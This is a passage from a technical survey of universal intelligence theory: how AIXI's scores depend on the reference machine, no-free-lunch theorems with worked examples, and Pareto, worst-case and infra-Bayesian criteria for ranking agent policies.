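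Some versions of AIXI have almost the lowest possible universal intelligence score. The lowest-scoring policy is a reward-minimising counterpart of AIXI, and a finite table can copy its first steps as well as it can copy AIXI's. An AIXI whose dogmatic prior favours this table will follow it. This agent has the highest possible universal intelligence on the reference machine that defines its prior, but its score on the ordinary machine is close to the minimum.

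One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the machine used for scoring, so that 99 per cent of the weight falls on one environment. In that environment, AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. The rest of the weight still covers every computable environment, but the score depends almost entirely on the first action. With 99.9 per cent of the weight on such an environment, every deterministic policy scores either at most 0.001 or at least 0.999.

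For any computable policy and any margin, there is a reference machine that puts the policy's score within that margin of the maximum. Leike and Hutter give the example of a policy that does nothing. The dogmatic prior puts nearly all the weight on an environment that punishes any activity, so it raises this policy's rank by lowering the value of other policies, without making doing nothing more rewarding.

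Doing nothing is clearly a degenerate solution, yet it can score close to the maximum. The definition already covers every computable environment, so adding environments cannot fix this. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and that a policy's score has no meaning until someone specifies the reference machine.

These results prove that bad reference machines exist, but not that a machine chosen for ordinary reasons would be one, and Legg and Veness's ranking held up under small changes to BF. Still, excluding the bad machines in a principled way requires a criterion that distinguishes them from the good ones.

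### Requiring short compilers

Hibbard had already argued that the choice of machine needs some restriction. One natural restriction is to require that the proposed machine can run on a trusted machine with a short compiler, or translator, which leaves little room for complicated hidden biases. One can also require a short compiler in the other direction, so that programs for the trusted machine do not become much longer on the proposed one.

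Leike and Hutter calculated upper limits for the compilers of their own machines. In the table, U is the ordinary machine and K is Kolmogorov complexity measured on U, so K(U) is the length of the shortest program that makes U imitate itself.

| Altered machine | Extra bits to run it on U | Extra bits to run U on it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior, lifetime m | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
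| Dogmatic prior, policy π and threshold ε | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

A limit on compiler length rules out the indifference prior if the agent lives long enough, because the compiler in the right-hand column gets longer as the agent's lifetime does. It has 90 bits for a lifetime of 90 steps and a million bits for a lifetime of a million steps.

The limit works much less well against the dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.01, the right-hand column comes to only 7 bits. The middle column grows with the complexity of the chosen policy, so the limit would exclude a dogma about an elaborate policy. But doing nothing and always opening the left door are very simple policies and add few bits. The limit therefore allows dogmas about simple policies, including some of the most obviously degenerate ones.

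A more basic problem with the requirement is that compiler length depends on the trusted machine, which someone must choose first.

### Müller's search for a natural machine

Müller tried to avoid this circle by letting the machines determine one another's weights. He started with the two machines in the example with a million coin tosses. The strange machine can imitate the natural one after reading a single bit, while the natural machine needs the whole million-bit string in its input to imitate the strange one. If unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate, we might be able to measure a machine's naturalness by how often other machines imitate it by chance.

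To make this precise, he defined a random walk over all universal machines. After a machine reads one bit, it handles the rest of its input as a different machine would, so in effect it has become that machine. The walk feeds in random bits and moves from machine to machine, skipping any that are not universal. If the walk settled into a *stationary distribution*, in which each machine has a fixed long-run share of the visits, those shares would be natural weights. Averaging over all machines with these weights would give every string a probability that does not depend on the choice of reference machine.

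Müller proved that no such distribution exists. He constructed an endless series of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. The machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the series. The chance of leaving the series is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third. Multiplying the chances of staying gives

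1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … ≈ 0.289

A walk that starts at M₁ therefore has about a 29 per cent chance of moving along the series forever without ever coming back. Because walks can escape this way, every machine's long-run share is zero. Müller compares the series to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

A stationary distribution does exist for some smaller sets of machines. In one of Müller's examples, every machine in the set resets to a particular universal machine whenever a certain word appears in its input. If the word has 8 bits, the walk spends at least 1/256 of its time at that machine. But someone has to choose the word and the machine, so the distribution still depends on an arbitrary choice.

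Müller then argues more generally that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will fail because of an ambiguity in how outputs are named. If a set of machines has a stationary distribution, renaming the output strings of every machine in the same computable way, for example by swapping two strings, gives a new set whose stationary distribution has exactly the same structure. Nothing in the mathematics favours the original set over the renamed one. He illustrates this with a box of gas, whose state can be described by listing the particles' positions first or their velocities first. The two descriptions are different strings for the same state.

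Measuring the simplicity of a renaming also requires a reference machine. Excluding complex renamings, such as a swap involving a string of a million random bits, therefore doesn't avoid the need to choose a machine.

### Adding exploration

Another remedy is to change the agent instead of the reference machine. A dogmatic prior does lasting harm only because the agent never tests it. An agent that sometimes tries actions it considers inferior will eventually open the right door and discover that the punishment does not come. Leike and Hutter give BayesExp as an existing example. It approaches the best achievable value on average over time, whichever reference machine is used.

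The drawback of exploration is that the agent must test true warnings as well as false ones. BayesExp takes exploratory actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous, and if one leads into a trap, the agent finds out too late to avoid it. Exploration also doesn't solve the problem for the intelligence measure, which still needs weights to rank agents.

### Averaging over machines, or using what one knows

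Newer versions of the theory still require the designer to choose the prior's weights. For example, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations, but these agents still start from a Solomonoff-type prior.

A designer who cannot decide on one machine might average over all of them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) studies this option for prediction. Its predictor has a *hyperprior*, a set of weights over universal machines, and mixes the machines' predictions. Young proved that the possible mixtures are exactly the priors that single universal machines produce. Averaging over machines is therefore equivalent to picking one machine, and the designer still has to choose a hyperprior.

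The hyperprior is still useful in one way, because data can update it. Young shows that conditioning it on a dataset amounts to replacing the reference machine with one that suits the data better. If the hyperprior gives a weight of 1/1,024 to the machine that generated the data, the predictor's total extra loss compared with that machine is less than 10 bits. The average extra loss therefore goes to zero as the dataset grows.

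In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) ask which machine is natural for a particular observer, instead of searching for one that is natural in an absolute sense. Their answer is an *information vantage point*, a reference computer together with all the information the observer can already look up. Something counts as simple from that vantage point if a short program can produce it. The text of *Hamlet* is long when written out, shorter as a compressed file, shorter still as a download command, and shortest as the words "Text of Hamlet" for a reader who has memorised the play.

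They prove a guarantee for a predictor that prefers programs that are short in this sense. Apart from a constant that depends only on the reference computer, a rival can outperform this predictor only to the extent that the rival's code contains information about the data that the observer lacks. The choice of reference computer matters less than before, because if the observer has access to a more suitable one, an interpreter for it is already part of the available information.

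This is a good justification for a predictor's starting point, but the guarantee compares two predictors on the same data. Two agents that open different doors receive different data, so the theorem does not rule out a dogmatic prior for an agent. Records of other people who opened the right door would help, if they are available.

Some researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg and Hutter, acknowledge in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) that the choice of machine may matter in practice, although theorists often consider it irrelevant in the limit. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. They also mention that the dependence on the machine could be an advantage. Critics object that an average over all computable worlds is the wrong measure for a system that has to be useful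 in this one, and choosing a different machine could shift the weights without excluding any world.

### Keeping only what every machine agrees on

Many theorists see no need for a natural machine. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) reviews how authors since Solomonoff have chosen a machine, including the common view that the choice is usually irrelevant because most of the theory's inequalities hold only up to a constant. Solomonoff required a machine that can imitate any other once it has read a suitable prefix. This excludes some machines that are merely optimal, whose shortest programs are at most a constant longer than those of any other machine. It still allows Müller's strange machine, which needs only the prefix 1 to imitate the natural one.

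*Realism about the external world* (2026) turns the common view into a rule for reading theories of this type. A statement counts as a prediction of the theory only if it is true for every choice of universal machine. Under this rule, dependence on the choice of machine does no harm, provided that enough statements meet this condition.

For Solomonoff induction, many do. After a long run of ones, for example, the predicted probability of another one approaches 1 on every machine.

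If a ranking must hold for every reference machine, universal intelligence cannot rank any two deterministic policies that act differently after some history both can reach. One can define an environment that produces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the first policy's action and 0 forever for the second's. The first policy scores higher if the reference machine gives this environment enough weight, and the second scores higher if the machine gives enough weight to the same environment with the rewards swapped. Any comparison of their intelligence therefore has to specify the machine, as Legg and Veness did when they chose BF.

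## No-free-lunch theorems: when every policy scores the same

Giving every environment the same weight avoids the choice of a reference machine, but this is possible only for a finite class of environments. If the class contains every possible continuation of what an agent has seen, equal weights make the past useless for predicting the future, and every policy gets the same average score. Mathematicians call results of this kind *no-free-lunch theorems*.

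### Eight functions on three points

The best-known version, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, is about search. Each of a finite number of points has a hidden value, and an algorithm queries one point after another to find a high value. Wolpert and Macready proved that all algorithms that never query the same point twice do equally well on average, when every possible assignment of values to points has equal weight.

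The proof is easy to follow with three points, A, B and C, each with a hidden value of 0 or 1, which gives eight possible functions. In the table, the fixed search queries A, B and C in that order. The adaptive search queries B first, then A if B is 1 or C if B is 0, and then the remaining point.

| Values at A, B, C | Results of the fixed search | Results of the adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
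| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Both searches produce the same eight sequences of results, but for different functions. Four sequences start with a 1, six have a 1 in the first two places, and seven have a 1 somewhere, so each search finds a 1 within one query for 1/2 of the functions, within two for 3/4, and within three for 7/8.

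The same is true of any search that does not repeat itself. Whatever the results so far, half of the remaining functions have a 1 at the next point queried. Each query therefore halves the set of remaining functions, and each full sequence of results belongs to exactly one function. Any performance measure that depends only on the results therefore has the same average for every such search. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) points out that a search that climbs towards higher values finds the maximum no faster, on average, than one that descends. Repeating queries matters, since a search that queries only A never gets beyond 1/2.

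### The exact condition

Equal weights for all functions are sufficient for the tie but not necessary. The tie holds if and only if functions that contain the same values in a different arrangement have equal weight, a condition Everitt and colleagues take from earlier work by Igel and Toussaint. The three functions with a single 1 must share one weight, and so must the three with two 1s, but these two weights can differ.

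If all functions in a class have equal weight and all others have none, a no-free-lunch theorem holds only if the class is *closed under permutation*, meaning that shuffling any function's values among the points gives a function that is also in the class. For example, the three functions that are 1 at one of the points A, B and C and 0 at the other two form such a class, and every search needs two queries on average to find the 1. If the function with its 1 at C is removed, the class is no longer closed. A search that starts with A and B then needs 1.5 queries on average, while one that starts with C needs 2.5.

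Many useful classes of functions are not closed under permutation. Smooth curves are one example, because shuffling the values of a smooth curve usually makes it jagged.

### Predicting unseen cases

The same counting argument applies to learning from examples. Ebtekar and colleagues consider functions that assign each whole number from 0 to 18 a whole number in the same range. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to guess the value for 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit the data, and they are divided equally among the 19 possible answers. Most people would guess 0, because they assume that every number goes to itself. But the remainder of x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 after dividing by 19 also fits the data, and it sends 0 to 9.

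Experience with earlier problems does not help either, because predicting which function will come next is another learning problem of the same kind. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary population of creatures, each born with one of these functions at random. The creatures face a new number each day, and only those that give the right answer survive. Those alive after three days have been right three times, but only 1 in 19 of them survives the fourth day, the same as by chance. Selection preserves useful biases but cannot create one if the initial population is uniform.

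### Agents and reward-inverted twins

The simplest no-free-lunch theorem for agents pairs each environment with a *reward-inverted twin*, which gives a reward of 1 − r wherever the original gives r. An agent that cannot see its rewards behaves identically in both. If its value in the original is V, its value in the twin is 1 − V, because the discount weights add up to 1. Its average over the pair is therefore 1/2, whatever its policy. The same is true of the single, final choice between two doors, where the agent sees its reward too late to use it.

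One twin per environment is not enough if the agent can react to its rewards. When the agent chooses again at every step, left-pays and right-pays are still twins, but the "try and keep" policy averages 0.975 over the pair with γ = 0.95. To restore the tie, the class must also include environments that invert the reward at some steps and not at others. For two steps, this gives four environments:

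| Door that pays at steps 1 and 2 | Rewards for "always left" | Rewards for "try and keep" |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Left, right | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Right, left | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Right, right | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Each policy now gets each sequence of rewards exactly once, so both average 1/2 at every step. The learner loses its advantage because the first reward no longer gives any information about the second. Under the indifference prior, masks that reverse the agent's actions independently at each step produce a tie in a similar way.

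### Hibbard's two results

Hibbard proved a version of the theorem for intelligence measures. His environments are finite state machines, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, the observation and the reward. He gave equal weight to all machines with the same number of states and required that no machine ever return to an earlier state. Every agent then has the same measured intelligence, which is the plain average of the possible reward values. If rewards can be 0, 0.2 or 1, every agent scores 0.4.

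The proof groups machines that differ only in the reward they give for one action in one state. An agent can visit that state only once, so it cannot learn about the reward before receiving it. The agent therefore reaches the state with the same probability in every machine of the group, and each possible reward is equally frequent within the group. If states could repeat, an agent could try an action, see that it gives a high reward and choose it again.

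Hibbard argues that the real universe meets the condition on states because, by the second law of thermodynamics, it never returns exactly to an earlier state. Agents still differ in intelligence in practice. People predict from situations that are similar rather than identical, and this works because similar situations tend to have similar results, a connection that equal weights remove.

His other result concerns the weighting by program length. For any chosen environment, he constructed a universal machine that runs it when the program is the single bit 1. Programs that start with between one and n zeros, followed by a 1, never finish. If a program starts with n + 1 zeros, the machine runs the rest as an ordinary program. The chosen environment then has a weight of 1/2, and all others have a combined weight of at most 2^(−n), which is below 0.01 for n = 7. An agent's score is therefore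 almost exactly half its value in the chosen environment.

To prevent this, Hibbard proposed basing the reference machine on an ordinary programming language with numerical operations. Short programs in this language often respond smoothly to the agent's actions, which lets the agent learn from similar cases. In Hibbard's longer version, the programs also have minimum and maximum lengths, so that no single very short program can dominate the score. The proposal deliberately favours environments that resemble the physical world.

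### How much a preference for simplicity helps

Weighting by program length breaks the tie because it gives different weights to functions that have the same values at different points. Suppose one of a million points has the value 1 and the others have the value 0. The function with the 1 at the first point has a short program, but some of the other functions need programs of at least 19 bits, because there are fewer than a million shorter programs. If the first function's program has 10 bits, that function gets at least 500 times the weight of those functions. Everitt and colleagues used this argument to prove that some searches do better than others under the universal distribution if there are enough points.

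They also proved that the advantage is limited. A needle-in-a-haystack function, which is 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else, is fairly simple because describing it requires only the position of the 1. For a million points, that takes about 20 bits plus a constant, compared with about a million bits for a typical random function. But each 0 that a search finds rules out only one position, so if all positions are weighted equally, the search needs about 500,000 queries on average to find the 1.

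The universal distribution gives needle functions at least a fixed share of the weight, however many points there are. Every search, even an uncomputable one, therefore needs an expected number of queries that grows in proportion to the number of points. A computable search has a further problem, because a short program can simulate the search on every function and select one where the search finds the maximum last.

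Everitt and colleagues warn against reading too much into these limits. For a search algorithm with a 100-bit description, the guaranteed minimum number of queries is roughly 2^(−100) times the number of points, which is far less than one even for a trillion points. So some searches may still be much faster than others. The results do show that a simple function can be hard to search.

Simplicity is more useful for learning from examples. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out that if every sequence of sky colours has the same weight, then after a thousand years of blue skies, green is as likely as blue tomorrow. They prove that under a simplicity prior, some algorithm has an average error below 1/2 on yes-or-no labels, provided that there are enough training examples and the number of unseen cases is fixed. They call this result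 "extremely weak" because the error may be only just below 1/2.

They proved a stronger guarantee for an idealised learner that always picks the simplest rule consistent with its examples. When the training share is small and the inputs are simple to describe, the learner's error rate is at most about twice the true rule's complexity in bits, divided by the number of training examples. For a 1,000-bit rule and 100,000 examples, this limit is about 2 per cent.

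The guarantee requires a broad selection of examples. In one illustration, the inputs are the sixteen strings of four bits, and the correct label is the first bit. If the learner sees only the eight strings that start with 0, the simplest rule that fits them is to label everything 0, which is wrong for the other eight. A random selection would very likely avoid this, but an agent that chooses its own actions is not guaranteed a random selection.

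### Real data and neural networks

The guarantees for simple problems matter in practice only if real problems are simple. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested this by using trained neural networks to compress the labels of image collections and tables of data. Random labels cannot be compressed much, but labels that a network predicts well can be described briefly, even counting the size of the network. For most datasets, the labels compressed to far below the size expected for random labels.

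They also proved their own no-free-lunch theorem. On random labels, a classifier can beat chance only as far as its program is long enough to store information about those labels. A 10,000-bit classifier can almost never shorten the encoding of a million random yes-or-no labels by more than about 1 per cent.

The networks themselves were biased toward simple patterns, even outside the field they were designed for. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data on topics such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. Although the tables had no spatial structure, the networks still learned well enough to yield meaningful guarantees about their performance on new cases. The language model GPT-3 gave much higher probability to number sequences with short formulas. This bias was stronger in larger versions and was present even in untrained networks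 with random settings.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) gives an example where the theorem applies exactly. There are 2^128 ways to label the 128 possible strings of seven bits, and any learner's error on unseen strings, averaged over all these labellings, is 0.5. A deep network still does better than chance on the simpler labellings, so it must do worse than chance on some others, but most of these have no pattern that anyone would want to learn.

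This explains why one type of network can work on many kinds of data, but it cannot prove that future data will also be simple. The finding that past datasets were compressible is itself past experience, so Ebtekar and colleagues' result for successive problems applies to it.

### What the theorems mean for justifying a learning method

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On this view, choosing the method that does best on held-back data (cross-validation) is no more justified than choosing the one that does worst ("anti-cross-validation").

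Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, dispute this conclusion. Their example is a person who predicts each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. In one history a rule makes no mistakes, in three it makes one mistake, in three it makes two, and in one it makes three. This is true of every rule, whether it expects the past to continue, expects the opposite, or always predicts "tasty". Weighting all histories equally therefore does not exclude degenerate solutions.

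They argue that using equal weights amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything, so it is not a neutral starting point. With equal weights, the chance of another tasty breakfast is still one half after any number of them. They also cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who points out that for infinite sequences this weighting gives probability 1 to the uncomputable ones. It therefore gives no weight to the computable sequences, which universal intelligence is about.

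Wolpert answered the charge that equal weights are arbitrary by arguing that, among all possible weightings, one algorithm beats its rival under as many as it loses. Sterkenburg and Grünwald respond that this argument repeats the assumption one level up, since it treats all weightings as equal. They think Wolpert has to justify the equal weights and has not done so.

They accept a weaker statement that needs no weights. Every algorithm that uses only data does badly in some situation where another such algorithm does well. Many standard methods avoid this limit because they also take as input a *model*, a set of candidate rules chosen by the user. One can then prove that a method does nearly as well as the best rule in the model. Whatever the model, this justifies choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the training data rather than the one with the most. The user still has to justify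 the choice of model for the problem at hand.

### Does this rule out general intelligence?

Some writers infer from the theorems that general intelligence is impossible. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that no notion of general learning is independent of the distribution of tasks, and that fixing a distribution gives up any claim to universality. The first claim is correct, but the second does not follow, because a universal prior is a particular distribution that still gives positive weight to every computable environment. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) offers Solomonoff induction as proof that general learning is possible if the world has some structure, even if nobody specifies which kind.

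The question became a public dispute in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He argued that humans are highly specialised and seem general only to themselves. As an example, he said that people play chess badly compared with machines because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory.

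Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder, Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the tasks it learns. But he argued that brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines, whose architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

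LeCun and three co-authors responded a few weeks later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny that they confuse the two terms and argue that humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if brains are approximately Turing machines, their limited memory, time and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The paper cites the no-free-lunch theorem against definitions that cover every computable task, and calls Legg and Hutter's definition "not feasible". It adds that a system dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each.

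The theorem does not support this objection to Legg and Hutter, because their measure weights environments unequally. The argument about energy assumes that every task gets a similar share, but an agent can score well on the measure while neglecting all but a finite number of environments, though that number may be far too large for any real machine. Better evidence for Goldfeder and colleagues' practical claim is that training on one task can harm performance on another, and that planning in arbitrary environments is often computationally intractable.

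Hassabis's claim has a problem too, if it means that one computable learner can learn everything computable. For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence whose next bit is always the opposite of the one the predictor considers more likely. A predictor with more computing time could learn that sequence, but Ebtekar and colleagues note that another sequence would defeat that predictor in the same way. "Success in every environment" is therefore possible in the weak sense that each computable sequence has some predictor that learns it, but not in the strong sense that one computable predictor learns them all. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem only because it is uncomputable. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) rejects the claim for another reason, arguing that mathematics cannot adequately model the systems that a machine would need to model to have general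 intelligence.

Both sides can accept that specialists sometimes win at particular tasks. Genewein and colleagues accept that a specialised algorithm may beat even AIXI on a fixed set of benchmarks, but say that AIXI, given the same training data, eventually wins as the set broadens towards all computable tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, a system built to predict protein structures, as evidence for specialisation. On the other side, language models have since produced results in very different fields. Genewein and colleagues list a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. These results show the models' breadth, but not whether a specialist with the same resources would have done better.

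Goldfeder and colleagues propose to replace general intelligence with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new tasks. This definition does not require a system to do well at everything computable, but a single score for learning speed still depends on how much weight each task gets. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

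## Dominance and worst-case criteria

Averages over environments need weights, and both equal and unequal weights cause problems. One can avoid weights by comparing two policies environment by environment, or by judging each policy only by the environment where it does worst. Over the class of all computable environments, these criteria rule out almost no policies. They become useful for narrower classes, or when each hypothesis about the world has its own standard of success.

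### Every policy is Pareto optimal

A policy is *Pareto optimal* in a class of environments if no other policy dominates it there. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Hutter's earlier proof, from 2002, that AIXI is Pareto optimal under any universal prior had seemed to favour AIXI, but it therefore doesn't distinguish AIXI from other policies in that class.

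The proof starts by assuming that a rival dominates a given policy. The rival does better in some environment, so the two policies must choose different actions after some history that both can reach. Let k be the first step at which they differ. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" for the given policy, of the same kind that can reverse a ranking when the reference machine changes. It reproduces the shared history whatever the agent does, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the given policy's action at step k and 0 forever if it takes any other.

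Both policies earn the same reward before step k. From that step on, the original policy earns all the available reward and the rival earns none, so with geometric discounting their values differ by γ^(k−1). The rival does worse in this environment, so it does not dominate the original policy. The same construction applies to every other rival, so no policy dominates the original one.

In the two-door example, when the agent can choose again at every step, "try and keep" dominates "always left" in the class that contains only left-pays and right-pays. The two policies first disagree after the left door has given 0, when "always left" opens it again and "try and keep" switches to the right door. The buddy environment for "always left" gives 0 at the first step, then 1 forever if the agent opens the left door again and 0 forever if it opens the right. Adding this one environment to the class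 is enough to end the dominance, because with γ = 0.95, "always left" has value 0.95 there and "try and keep" has value 0.

A buddy environment is computable even if the policy is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. It also has finitely many states. The one for "always left" needs four states, one each for the first step, the second step, and the two permanent rewards. Leike and Hutter point out that Pareto optimality is therefore trivial for much smaller classes too. The criterion excludes policies only if the class leaves out environments that reward foolish actions. Balanced Pareto optimality, which compares weighted sums, can distinguish between policies in the full class, but it again depends on the weights.

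### Worst-case value

The *maximin* criterion selects the policy whose lowest value across the class of environments is highest. It works well in the two-door class with further tries because it ranks "try and keep" above the hard-coded plans.

The worst-case criterion excludes no policy when it is applied to all computable environments. One of these environments always gives a reward of 0, so every policy has a worst-case value of 0, and AIXI ties with a policy that does nothing. Removing that environment does not help, because others always give 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and no policy can guarantee any fixed value above 0. The criterion would work only if one removed every environment in which all policies do badly.

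### Worst-case regret

*Minimax regret*, which dates back to Leonard Savage's 1951 work, avoids this problem by comparing each policy with the best achievable value in each environment. In an environment that always gives 0, the best achievable value is also 0, so every policy has zero regret and the environment no longer affects the comparison.

Minimax regret gives only a weak guarantee, however, when the choice between two doors is final. A policy's regrets in the two environments add up to 1, so even the best policy, a coin flip, has a worst-case regret of one half. With a hundred doors and a reward behind only one, any policy picks some door with probability at most 1/100, and if the reward is behind that door, the policy's regret is at least 0.99.

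Over the full class of computable environments, all deterministic policies have the same worst-case regret. Whatever a policy's first action is, some environment gives reward 0 forever after that action and reward 1 forever after any other. The policy's regret there is 1, the highest possible, so AIXI again scores the same as a policy that does nothing. A policy can lower its worst-case regret by randomising its first action, but this makes it less predictable without making it more competent.

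### When mistakes can be undone

Minimax regret separates good policies from bad ones if the class contains only environments where a mistake loses a limited amount of reward. In a multi-armed bandit, for example, a bad choice loses only that step's reward. Theorists usually count regret here as an undiscounted sum over m steps. With k arms, the best guarantee that holds for every bandit grows in proportion to √(km). For two arms, √(km) is about 141 after 10,000 steps and 1,414 after a million, so the average regret per step falls from 0.014 to 0.0014, apart from a constant factor.

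This excludes the hard-coded plans. If another arm is better, a policy that always pulls the same arm loses a fixed amount at every step, so its regret grows in proportion to m.

A *Markov decision process* is an environment in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Here an action can also put the agent in a bad position. The *diameter* d of such an environment is the expected number of steps the agent needs to travel between the two most distant states by the fastest route. With S states and A actions, no policy can guarantee regret over m steps that grows more slowly than √(SAdm). A trap makes the diameter infinite, because no route leads out.

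Such guarantees also require that the class contain the true environment. An agent that considers only bandits with fixed odds has no guarantee if somebody changes the odds in response to its choices.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

An agent in the physical world can hardly meet this condition, because the world is far more complex than any description the agent can hold. The presence of other agents makes the condition even harder to meet. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. If Bob uses a strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class, his strategy may itself lie outside the class, which would make Alice's assumption false.

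*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, allows hypotheses to be incomplete. A hypothesis is a set of environments that share certain features and may differ in everything else. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. The robot can assign fixed probabilities to how objects move, but only ranges of probabilities to how people behave. People may also change their behaviour in response to the robot's earlier actions.

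The agent chooses the policy with the highest *guaranteed value*, which is the policy's lowest value across the environments in the set. If each set contains a single environment, this is ordinary Bayesian reasoning.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two arms. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process sets both probabilities again at each step. The table shows the guaranteed reward per step and the largest regret per step for three policies.

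| Policy | Guaranteed reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always arm 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Always arm 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Arm 2 with probability 5/8, otherwise arm 1 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees 0.4. Minimax regret would favour the mixture, which has a lower guarantee but never falls as far behind the better arm as arm 2 can. A Bayesian agent's choice depends on its prior. It pulls arm 1 if it is certain that the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, and arm 2 if it spreads its belief evenly over the allowed range.

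The infra-Bayesian agent stays with arm 2 even if arm 1 has given more reward for a thousand steps. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct, since an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and lower its reward probability as soon as the agent switches. If the probabilities are constant at 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, the agent loses an expected 0.3 per step forever. It can learn only if it also considers more specific hypotheses, such as that arm 1 always gives reward with a probability of at least 0.6.

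### Updating without forgetting the other branch

Worst-case reasoning can make an agent abandon its plan halfway. Suppose a hypothesis contains two environments, and a signal appears with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. If the signal does not appear, the agent receives 1. If the signal appears, the agent chooses between a risky bet, which yields 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and a safe bet, which yields 0.1 in both.

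Before the signal, a plan to take the risky bet has an expected reward of 1 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second, so it guarantees 0.9. A plan to take the safe bet guarantees only 0.19. Now suppose the signal appears and the agent considers only what can still happen. The risky bet then guarantees 0 and the safe bet 0.1, so the agent switches to the safe bet.

Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by attaching two numbers to each environment. One is a scale factor for the probability of what the agent has seen, and the other is an offset equal to the expected reward from the branches that did not occur. After the signal, the first environment has a scale of 0.9 and an offset of 0.1, and the second has a scale of 0.1 and an offset of 0.9. The risky bet still guarantees 0.9 and the safe bet 0.19, so the agent keeps to its plan. A final rescaling step changes these numbers but not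 their order.

### A trial with hidden traps

Aryal and colleagues built a small working agent of this kind and tested it on two arms that give a reward with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. The agent does not know which arm is which, and in a safe world that is all it has to learn. In a risky world, the arm that gives rewards more often also has a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has no such probability and prepares for the worse of the two cases. All the agents in the table choose the action that currently looks best.

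| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

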